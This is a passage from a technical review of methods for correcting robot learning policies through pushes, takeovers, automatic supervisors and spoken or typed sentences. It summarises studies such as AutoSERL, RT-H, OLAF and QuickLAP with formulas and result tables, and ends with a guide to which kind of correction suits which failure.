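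If the robot plans far enough ahead, a person can correct the plan before the robot carries it out. BRIDGE turns each sentence into a change to the remaining path. "Go faster" doubles the speed, and "a little" or "a lot" makes the change smaller or larger, up to a factor of three. If the person names a part of her body, the change fades with distance from it:

new speed = old speed × (1 + (k − 1) exp(−d² / 2σ²))

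Here k is the requested factor, d is the distance from that part of the body, and σ is 7 centimeters. If she asks the robot to go twice as fast near her wrist, it moves at twice its old speed at the wrist, 1.6 times its old speed at 7 centimeters away, and 1.1 times its old speed at 14 centimeters away.

This works only if the plan covers more time than the supervisor needs to respond. Many VLAs output about one second of movement at a time, which doesn't give her time to review it. Bahnam and colleagues' network sends commands straight to the motors, so there is no plan for her to see. Wang and colleagues leave open how to adapt BRIDGE to policies that choose actions as they run.

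### Handing the supervising to a program

A program can respond within a single time step and doesn't get bored. Liu, Yu and colleagues used one to replace the operator in HIL-SERL. Their system, AutoSERL, works from one demonstration and follows three rules:

- It compares the position of the robot's hand with a section of the demonstrated path that moves forward during the run. If the hand is more than 2 centimeters from the nearest point in that section, and the point isn't behind it, the system moves the hand there.
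- If the robot makes no progress for 20 steps while working on the object, the system moves it back to a safe point and replays that part of the demonstration.
- Once the robot completes a run with fewer than ten interventions, the system switches them off.

The researchers measured how many minutes of training each method needed before the policy succeeded in 50 out of 50 runs:

| Task | AutoSERL | HIL-SERL |
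|---|---|---|
| Inserting a USB plug | 8 | 6 |
| Inserting a power plug | 8 | 8 |
| Hanging up a clothes hanger | 33 | 48 |
| Hanging up correction tape | 25 | 60 |
| Hanging up a spoon | 35 | 70 |
| Opening a drawer | 45 | 45 |

HIL-SERL also started with 20 demonstrations, while AutoSERL had one. SERL, the version without interventions, succeeded in at most 20 of 50 runs after the same training time as AutoSERL. Every run in these tests started from the same position, which makes it easier for a single demonstration to be enough.

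Without the rule about switching off, success in the drawer task peaked and then fell. The researchers attribute the drop to the policy relying too much on the corrections and to recoveries that the system triggered by mistake. An automatic supervisor can therefore limit a robot's performance, as a less skilled person can.

A person still has to record the demonstration, choose two recovery points on it and mark each training run as a success or a failure. AutoSERL also struggles when a task can go wrong in many ways. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the gripper closed without picking up a ring. AutoSERL moved the arm back to the demonstrated path, and the robot carried on with the delivery without the ring.

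Their own system, published in October 2026, learns when to help. A network repeatedly chooses whether to let the robot's policy continue, steer the arm back to a demonstrated path, or run a task program that locates objects with the cameras and moves the arm and gripper in preset ways. The network learns from the reward that follows each choice, minus a small penalty for time and for each use of help. When the gripper missed the ring, the task program opened the gripper and tried again.

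The system also regularly has the robot work alone, for periods that lengthen when the robot does well. Otherwise a reliable task program might do all the work, and the network would never get evidence that the policy had improved. Engineers could test human supervisors' corrections in the same way, by letting the robot work alone where a failure would do little harm and comparing the results with and without corrections.

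Lin and colleagues compared four methods on five tasks with a real arm, including inserting a tube, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel:

| Method | Success after training | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene (recovery learned beforehand) | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

Each success rate comes from 300 runs, so the six-point lead is about 2.2 standard errors. The lead is probably real, but results can also vary between training sessions, and UniIntervene did slightly better at wiping the whiteboard. The reduction in human work is much clearer. In an hour of training, a person would steer for about 32 minutes with HIL-SERL and 28 seconds with UniIntervene++.

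A person or a program still controlled the robot for 56.04% of its training steps, with programs providing most of this help. The help decreased as the policy improved. In the ring task, the policy's share of control rose from 35.78% to 90.51% while its success rate rose from zero to 88.33%. The success rate was zero on both tasks where the researchers removed the task program, so the method depends on having a program that can already do much of the task.

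The person remains as an emergency override, mostly early in training, when the policy may move the arm somewhere unsafe. People tend to stop paying attention when they steer for only 28 seconds in an hour, so this arrangement is safest where the robot can't do much damage before the person notices.

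## Choosing between an action and a sentence

A person who steers a robot for only half a minute per hour of training gives it very few corrections, so each one has to teach it as much as possible. She can correct the robot by moving it or by saying what she wants, and it gets different information from each.

ALOHA, a two-armed research robot, records 14 target joint positions 50 times a second, so a ten-second takeover produces 500 actions, or 7,000 numbers. These numbers specify exactly how to move from one position in one room, but not why the operator moved the robot that way or what the operator would want elsewhere. The six-word correction "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" names an object, implies a reason and applies to every path past a laptop.

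*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system that uses language to choose the features in a robot's reward function and demonstrations to set their weights. When a robot has no feature for what a person wants, a push can't teach it much. In FLEX, a language model adds the missing feature and writes the code that measures it. It also broadens features that are too narrow and removes irrelevant ones. For example, after a sentence about a laptop, it adds a feature for distance from the laptop, extends that feature to all electronic devices, and removes a feature about a bowl.

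In seven scenarios on a small grid, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible path. A method that could only add features scored between 0.59 and 1.00. Twelve people who typed corrections for a simulated arm rated FLEX significantly better than two rival methods at understanding what they meant. But FLEX doesn't use information about amounts, as in "stay even further away from the laptop", and it relies on the language model's common sense, which doesn't cover unusual personal preferences.

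### Feedback as a choice from a set of options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan, in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), describe pushes, takeovers and sentences with a single formula. They treat each as a choice from a set of options. An option c stands for one or more paths, and the person is more likely to choose it if those paths are good by her own weights θ:

P(c | θ) = exp(β × V(c)) / (sum of exp(β × V(c′)) over all options c′)

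V(c) is the average value of the paths that c stands for, and β measures how reliably she picks the best option. This extends the noisily rational model of pushes to other kinds of feedback. When she pushes the arm, she chooses among all possible pushes, and each stands for the bent path it would produce. When she steers, she chooses among all possible movements. When she speaks, she chooses among all possible sentences, and each stands for every path that fits it.

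The robot should therefore learn partly from what the person didn't choose. Suppose a robot is carrying a mug too high and considers two possibilities, that she wants the mug low and upright or that she wants it low and doesn't care about the tilt. In the first case, a low upright path is worth 2 to her and a low tilted path is worth 0. In the second, both are worth 2. She can say "lower", which fits both paths, or "lower, and keep it upright", which fits only the upright one.

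If she cares about the tilt, "lower" is worth 1 on average and the longer sentence is worth 2. With β = 1, she says just "lower" 27% of the time. If she doesn't care, she says it 50% of the time. If the robot initially considers both cases equally likely, hearing just "lower" should raise its probability that she doesn't care to 65%.

The conclusion would be wrong if she had only an "up" button and a "down" button, because she could not have asked for an upright mug. Pressing "down" would then be no evidence about the tilt. A robot that assumes she had more options than she did will infer too much from what she left out.

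Steering offers far more options than speaking, so a takeover can in principle be much more precise, but people often can't produce the movement they want. In *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (2026), a trained policy sometimes needed help with a precise insertion in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, but the teleoperator succeeded only about 40% of the time at the default control setting. With a setting that doubled the operator's movements, the robot's hand reached the target sooner but overshot and wobbled, with a typical sideways error of 6.5 mm. A setting that halved the operator's movements made corrections more successful and quicker to collect. Precision matters more in takeovers than in demonstrations, because an operator can repeat a failed demonstration but can't reliably recreate the robot's mistake for a second attempt.

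Measured against the shortest possible movement, the eight people in *Q-OIL*'s study also steered less efficiently when they took over than when they gave full demonstrations. In the formula, a person with an awkward controller has a low β, so the robot should draw weaker conclusions from their movements.

### Short movement commands

*RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024) compared policies trained on verbal corrections with one trained on takeovers. The model, also called RT-H, was developed at Google DeepMind. For each decision, it first predicts a short phrase like "move arm forward" from the camera image and the task, such as "close the pistachio jar". It then predicts the movement from the image, the task and the phrase. A program derived more than 2,500 of these phrases from the recorded movements in 100,000 demonstrations.

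A person can replace the predicted phrase by typing another or pressing a shortcut key. The motion the network produces from the phrase depends on the context. For example, "move arm left" makes the arm carry a packet to a position above a bowl in one task and fit a lid onto a jar in another.

The researchers collected 30 corrected episodes for each of eight tasks and retrained only the step that predicts phrases. For comparison, they corrected RT-2, an older policy without phrases, by teleoperation. They collected the same number of episodes and trained on them with intervention weighted regression. Each policy had 80 test runs:

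| Policy | What it learned from | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-H | Corrected phrases | 40% | 63% |
| RT-H | Corrected phrases and the movements that followed | 40% | About 49% |
| RT-2 | Takeovers by teleoperation | 25% | 13% |

Belkhale and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. There are far fewer phrases than possible movements, so the policy needs fewer examples to learn which phrase to use. The policy itself also produces the movements that follow a corrected phrase, so they resemble its training data, while a person steering by hand may move the robot in ways that data doesn't include.

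The RT-H results suggest that phrases are more efficient than takeovers when corrections are few and the policy can already perform the movements, but they don't show that phrases are better in general. The two policies started from different levels, and nobody corrected RT-H by teleoperation. There was only one round of corrections, with little data per task. The drop from 25% to 13% is about two standard errors, so some of it could be chance. HG-DAgger did far better in the fleet experiments, which had hundreds of corrected runs per task.

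RT-H can't turn a phrase into a movement it hasn't learned. If the person asks it to move left over the bowl and it overshoots, she can only try another phrase, which can take longer than steering the arm herself. Belkhale and colleagues rarely saw this problem on familiar tasks, but it became more likely as tasks moved further from the training data.

### Turning spoken corrections into training data

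In *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024), people can use freer language, such as "use the sponge to open the bag wider". About every four seconds, a high-level policy chooses an instruction, and a low-level policy turns it into movements of the ALOHA robot's two arms. A person can say "stop" and then give her own instruction, which temporarily replaces the high-level policy's.

The system saves her sentence with the camera images, including those from the two seconds before she spoke. Engineers later retrain the high-level policy to give the same instruction in similar situations, while keeping the low-level policy frozen. The method is HG-DAgger with sentences instead of movements as the corrections.

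Shi and colleagues ran 20 trials per test and measured success at each stage of three long tasks. The table shows the gains over the original policy in percentage points:

| Task | Gain while a person gave spoken corrections | Gain after retraining, with no one helping |
|---|---|---|
| Packing three objects into a bag | 25 to 50 | 20 to 45 |
| Making a bag of trail mix | 30 to 45 | 15 to 20 |
| Cleaning a plate | 15 to 25 | 15 to 25 |

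The original policy never packed all three objects. After retraining, the robot began to correct itself, for example by generating an instruction to open the gripper wider before trying a grasp again. The people who spoke to it had no background in computer science or robotics research.

The robot often failed even when a person chose its instructions, and retraining brought its performance close to what it achieved with that person's help. Shi and colleagues conclude that further gains must come from a better low-level policy, which learns from teleoperation. The operators had to record movements such as "move the left arm towards me" while describing them aloud, and they recorded more whenever they wanted a command that the robot didn't know. So the robot could follow spoken corrections only because someone had first shown it the movements.

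Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction*, turn sentences into movements for use as training data. In their system, OLAF, a person stops the robot and types what it should have done. A language model receives the positions of the robot and the objects as numbers, along with a list of simple adjustments, such as moving a little to the left or closing the gripper, and chooses the one that best fits the sentence. Sirius would discard the robot's actions just before the stop, but OLAF adds the chosen adjustment to them and trains the policy on the result.

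Liu and colleagues tested OLAF on four simulated tasks, with 50 demonstrations and 100 supervised runs for each. These are the averages:

| What the policy learned from, besides the demonstrations | Success |
|---|---|
| The robot's own steps, unchanged | 46% |
| Steps changed by the language model without a sentence from the person | 55% |
| Steps changed using a short sentence ("move closer to the cup") | 57% |
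| Steps changed using a detailed sentence with directions | 64% |
| Takeovers, with HG-DAgger | 79% |
| Takeovers, weighted as in Sirius | 87% |
| Takeovers, weighted as in Sirius, plus OLAF's changed steps | 88% |

The policy learned much more from takeovers than from sentences, and adding sentences to well-weighted takeovers gained only about one point. About half of the gain from detailed sentences came from the language model's guess at what the robot should have done. The comparison somewhat favors takeovers, because the operator had robotics experience and the person who typed the sentences did not.

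On two real tasks, adding OLAF to takeovers raised success from 35.3% to 73.5% and from 52.9% to 70.6%, with 34 runs per test. The comparison policy copied whole runs, including the robot's mistakes, so it learned, for example, to drop an object and then pick it up again. Liu and colleagues didn't test a policy that left the mistakes out, so the sentences may account for only part of these gains.

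OLAF addresses a weakness of takeovers, which tend to teach a robot how to recover from mistakes instead of how to avoid them. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* reports that policies trained on late takeovers made 214 unnecessary recovery movements in 120 successful runs, compared with 21 for policies trained on takeovers that began before the mistake. So a person can also reduce the problem without words, by taking over earlier.

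### What one sentence can fix

Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, looked at why VLAs fail before deciding how to correct them. They gave two VLAs 74 unfamiliar instructions in simulation and sorted the failures into four kinds. The table shows each kind's share of the instructions that a model failed at least once:

| Kind of failure | Example | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
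|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding the task | Taking the bowl in the middle of the camera image instead of the middle one in the row | 47% | 50% |
| Picking the wrong object | Taking a can instead of the milk | 25% | 22% |
| Moving the wrong distance or using the wrong force | Closing the gripper a few centimeters too high | 23% | 22% |
| Failing to plan several steps | Finishing the first step and abandoning the second | 5% | 7% |

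Only one person labeled the failures, but the similar shares for two different models suggest that the pattern isn't peculiar to one of them.

The researchers' correction method deals only with wrong distances and forces. A person watches one failed run and writes a sentence such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model converts it into a direction, a size and a time window, and the system adds a small movement to the policy's own:

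corrected action = policy's action + w × φ(t)

The weight w gives the direction and size, as a fraction of the largest step the controller allows. "More" means between 0.5 and 0.8. The function φ(t) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 within the time window. After the window, the policy runs alone. The system reuses the same sentence in later runs of the task.

To test this on a real arm, Kwon and colleagues moved the robot's base, which made the policy miss its grasps. Each result covers 30 runs:

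| Task after the move | Without a sentence | With a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Picking and placing a familiar object (in each of two setups) | 10 | 30 |
| Picking and placing a new object | 2 | 24 |
| Folding a shirt | 0 | 0 |
| Stacking boxes | 0 | 0 |

Each sentence took 40 to 80 seconds to write and was used for ten runs. The sentences worked so well because the robot missed in the same way every time. They couldn't help with the shirt or the boxes, because the policy completed at most one step and adding a movement can't make up for the missing steps.

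A sentence can also cause failures in runs that would have succeeded. In one simulated task, the robot had to put a mug in a microwave and close the door. The original policy succeeded in 41 of 50 runs. Applying the correction to all 50 fixed five of the nine failures but made eight of the successful runs fail, so the total fell to 38. The study's main simulation results don't include this harm because the researchers applied corrections only to runs that had already failed.

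We can learn little about language as such from these experiments, because the system turns each sentence into a small action, much as if the person had nudged the arm at a set time. It therefore can't use the words that would fix the most common errors, such as "the other bowl". The person's judgment of size and timing seems to matter most. When a language model was given the same videos and wrote the corrections instead, it recovered none of the failures in up to ten attempts.

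The policy also doesn't learn anything. The system only replays the sentence, so a person has to write a new one whenever the task or setup changes.

A robot can keep a verbal correction if the correction changes something that lasts. In *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a language model controls the arm by writing programs that use separate tools for finding objects, choosing grasps and planning movements. When a person says "grasp the cup a little bit more to the left", the model revises the program and saves the lesson in a library that it reads before writing later programs.

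Six people corrected the robot on one task and then had it try a similar one. Using lessons saved from the first task, the robot succeeded at the second for four of the six people without further corrections. It failed for all six without those lessons. When people could correct it during the second task, the saved lessons cut the average number of requests for help per trial from 4.67 to 0.83.

In a larger test of eight tasks, programs written with up to five rounds of human corrections succeeded in 81% of runs on average, compared with 38% for programs corrected by a vision-language model. People noticed, for example, that the gripper was letting go too high because the depth camera had misjudged the height of a surface. But the programs still depended on their tools, and Chen and colleagues report that poor grasp suggestions limited the system.

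### Using words to interpret a push

A sentence can also help a robot work out which part of a push the person meant. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, combine the two in one update. They start from the all-at-once rule, which updates every weight after a push. A language model then reads what the person said and estimates three things for each feature: whether she was talking about it, how much its weight should change, and how certain this is. For each feature, the new weight is

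θ_new = θ_old + v / (v + s) × (s × ΔΦ + μ)

ΔΦ is how much the push changed the feature, and μ is the change in weight that the language model suggests. The less certain the language model is, the larger s is. The number v limits how far the weight can move, and it is large for features she mentioned and close to zero for the others.

In the earlier mug example, the person's hand slipped as she pressed down, so the mug's height changed by −0.3 and its tilt by +0.2, and the all-at-once rule led the robot to spill the coffee. Now she also says "lower". The language model marks height as relevant, suggests a change of −0.4 and is moderately certain, so v and s are both 1. For tilt, v is 0.01, s is 100 and μ is 0. The updates are:

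- Height: 0 + ½ × (1 × (−0.3) − 0.4) = −0.35
- Tilt: −0.5 + 0.01/100.01 × (100 × 0.2 + 0) = −0.498

The low, upright path now scores −0.49, the high path −0.53 and the low, tilted path −0.54, so the robot keeps the mug low and upright. This would still work if her hand had slipped further and changed the tilt by 0.35, whereas the one-at-a-time rule would fail.

The formula also adjusts how much weight the push and the sentence get. If the language model's suggested height is more certain, with s = 0.1, it gets 91% of the weight. If the person only says "careful!" and s is 10, the push gets 91%.

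Abi Nader and colleagues measured the error in the learned weights in simulations. For an arm that had to avoid a block, the error was 0.102 with pushes alone and 0.044 with QuickLAP, a 56% reduction. In a driving scene with a traffic cone and a puddle, it fell from 0.594 to 0.076, an 87% reduction. When words were used only to select which features the push should update, the arm's error was 0.100, so most of the improvement for the arm came from the language model's estimate of how much to change each weight.

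With simulated users, a version that updated the weights only from the language model's suggestions did about as well as the full method. But that version still used information from the push, because the language model was told which features the push had changed. Without that information, the version did worse.

Pushes mattered more in tests with real users. When twelve expert users corrected the arm in the block-avoiding task with a SpaceMouse and speech, both versions again did better than pushes alone. But when 15 non-experts corrected a simulated car with a steering wheel, the full method had significantly lower error than either the language-only version (p = 0.015) or pushes alone (p = 0.040). They said things like "move to the right lane", which didn't match any of the car's features, so the missing information had to come from the steering. Language also made up for steering mistakes.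 When one person said "stay away" while mistakenly steering toward an obstacle, combining the two inputs kept the car from learning the wrong preference.

The non-experts ranked the full method above both others and found it easier to understand than pushes alone, but not significantly easier to use. Processing the speech took about three to six seconds, so the words can improve the robot's later behavior, but only the push can help immediately.

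QuickLAP still needs a feature for whatever the person mentions. If the robot can't measure tilt, telling it to keep the mug upright won't help. FLEX's method of adding features could solve this problem, although nobody seems to have combined the two systems.

### Touch, speech and a screen

*MOMO* (Knauer, Fiorini and colleagues, 2026) lets the person choose between three ways of adjusting an industrial arm. The team built it at the German Aerospace Center for tasks such as inserting a bearing ring and finishing a surface.

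- **Touch:** The robot estimates from the energy of a push whether the person means to correct it. If so, it becomes easier to move and adds a point that its path must pass through. Distant parts of the path don't change.
- **Speech or typing:** A language model chooses from functions that engineers have written and tested, such as slowing down near an object or avoiding it. It fills in the details but writes no code of its own, so a misunderstood sentence can only trigger actions within limits the engineers have set.
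- **Screen:** The person can compare the old and new paths before the robot moves, and drag points to new positions.

At a 2025 trade fair, visitors tended to push the robot arm for small adjustments and speak for changes like "avoid the red box". They used the screen to inspect paths and move points precisely. Knauer and colleagues suggest combining these methods, for example by telling the robot to avoid a box, adjusting the new path by hand and checking it on the screen. They note that some people may not want to touch a moving robot.

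This is a sensible division of labor, but the evidence for it is informal. Knauer and colleagues don't report how many visitors used each method, how long corrections took or how accurate they were. Visitors at a robotics fair may also be more willing than most people to push a robot.

### When each works best

A takeover is the best correction when the robot lacks a movement that nobody can easily describe. Inserting a memory card depends on small adjustments to position and force while the parts are touching, and a person who can feel or see what is happening can make those adjustments without putting them into words. The recording is already in the form the policy needs. OLAF's results support choosing a takeover, since the robot learned much less from sentences than from takeovers in the same runs. Takeovers also work on a policy that has no language input. However, the person must be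 skilled enough to steer the robot, and the recording doesn't show which parts of the movement mattered.

Words work better than physical correction when the robot moves well but has the wrong goal. If it grasps the wrong bowl perfectly, steering it to the right one shows it how to reach that bowl in that place. The policy might need many such recordings, with the bowls in different positions, to learn what "the middle bowl" means. A person can say "the middle bowl" once, without special equipment or strength, and before the robot has made a mistake. This only works if the robot follows the instruction, and current VLAs often don't, as Park and colleagues found for instructions about how to carry out a task. RT-H, Yell At Your Robot and FLEX all needed a system designed to use language.

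Combining an action with a sentence makes most sense for preferences, where the robot can already do the task but does it in a way the person dislikes. The push shows roughly how far to move, and the words show which feature the person cares about. Bahety and colleagues' programs, built from takeovers and short descriptions, also support this. For teaching a missing skill, the extra sentence may not be worth the effort, since in OLAF it added only about a point to the gains from well-weighted takeovers.

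Kwon and colleagues recommend identifying the kind of failure before choosing how to correct it. The table applies this advice to the errors discussed here. No study has compared all of these methods on the same robot, so the table is a starting point for testing.

| What went wrong | What to try first | When to try something else |
|---|---|---|
| Someone or something is in danger | Stop the robot or take control, and explain afterward | The robot moves too fast for a person to react, so it needs automatic protection |
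| The robot misses by about the same amount every time | One sentence giving direction, size and timing, or a small recorded adjustment | The correction breaks runs that used to succeed |
| The robot misses in a different way each time | Takeovers, followed by retraining | The operator can't do the task reliably |
| The robot doesn't know the movement | Demonstrations or takeovers | The robot is already better than the operator, so people should judge its results instead |
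| The movement is too precise for the operator | Takeovers with finer control settings | She still fails often, so people should mark successes and failures while the robot practices |
| The robot picks the wrong object | A sentence naming the right one | The policy ignores the sentence, so it needs varied demonstrations labeled with instructions |
| The robot skips a step or does steps in the wrong order | A sentence naming the next step | The robot has no separate policy for choosing steps, or can't carry out the step |
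| The robot does the task in a way the person dislikes | A push with a few words saying what it is for | The robot has no feature for what she cares about |
| The robot ignores something important, such as a laptop | A sentence naming it, then demonstrations to show how much it matters | The feature is hard to put into words, so she should show it by moving the arm |
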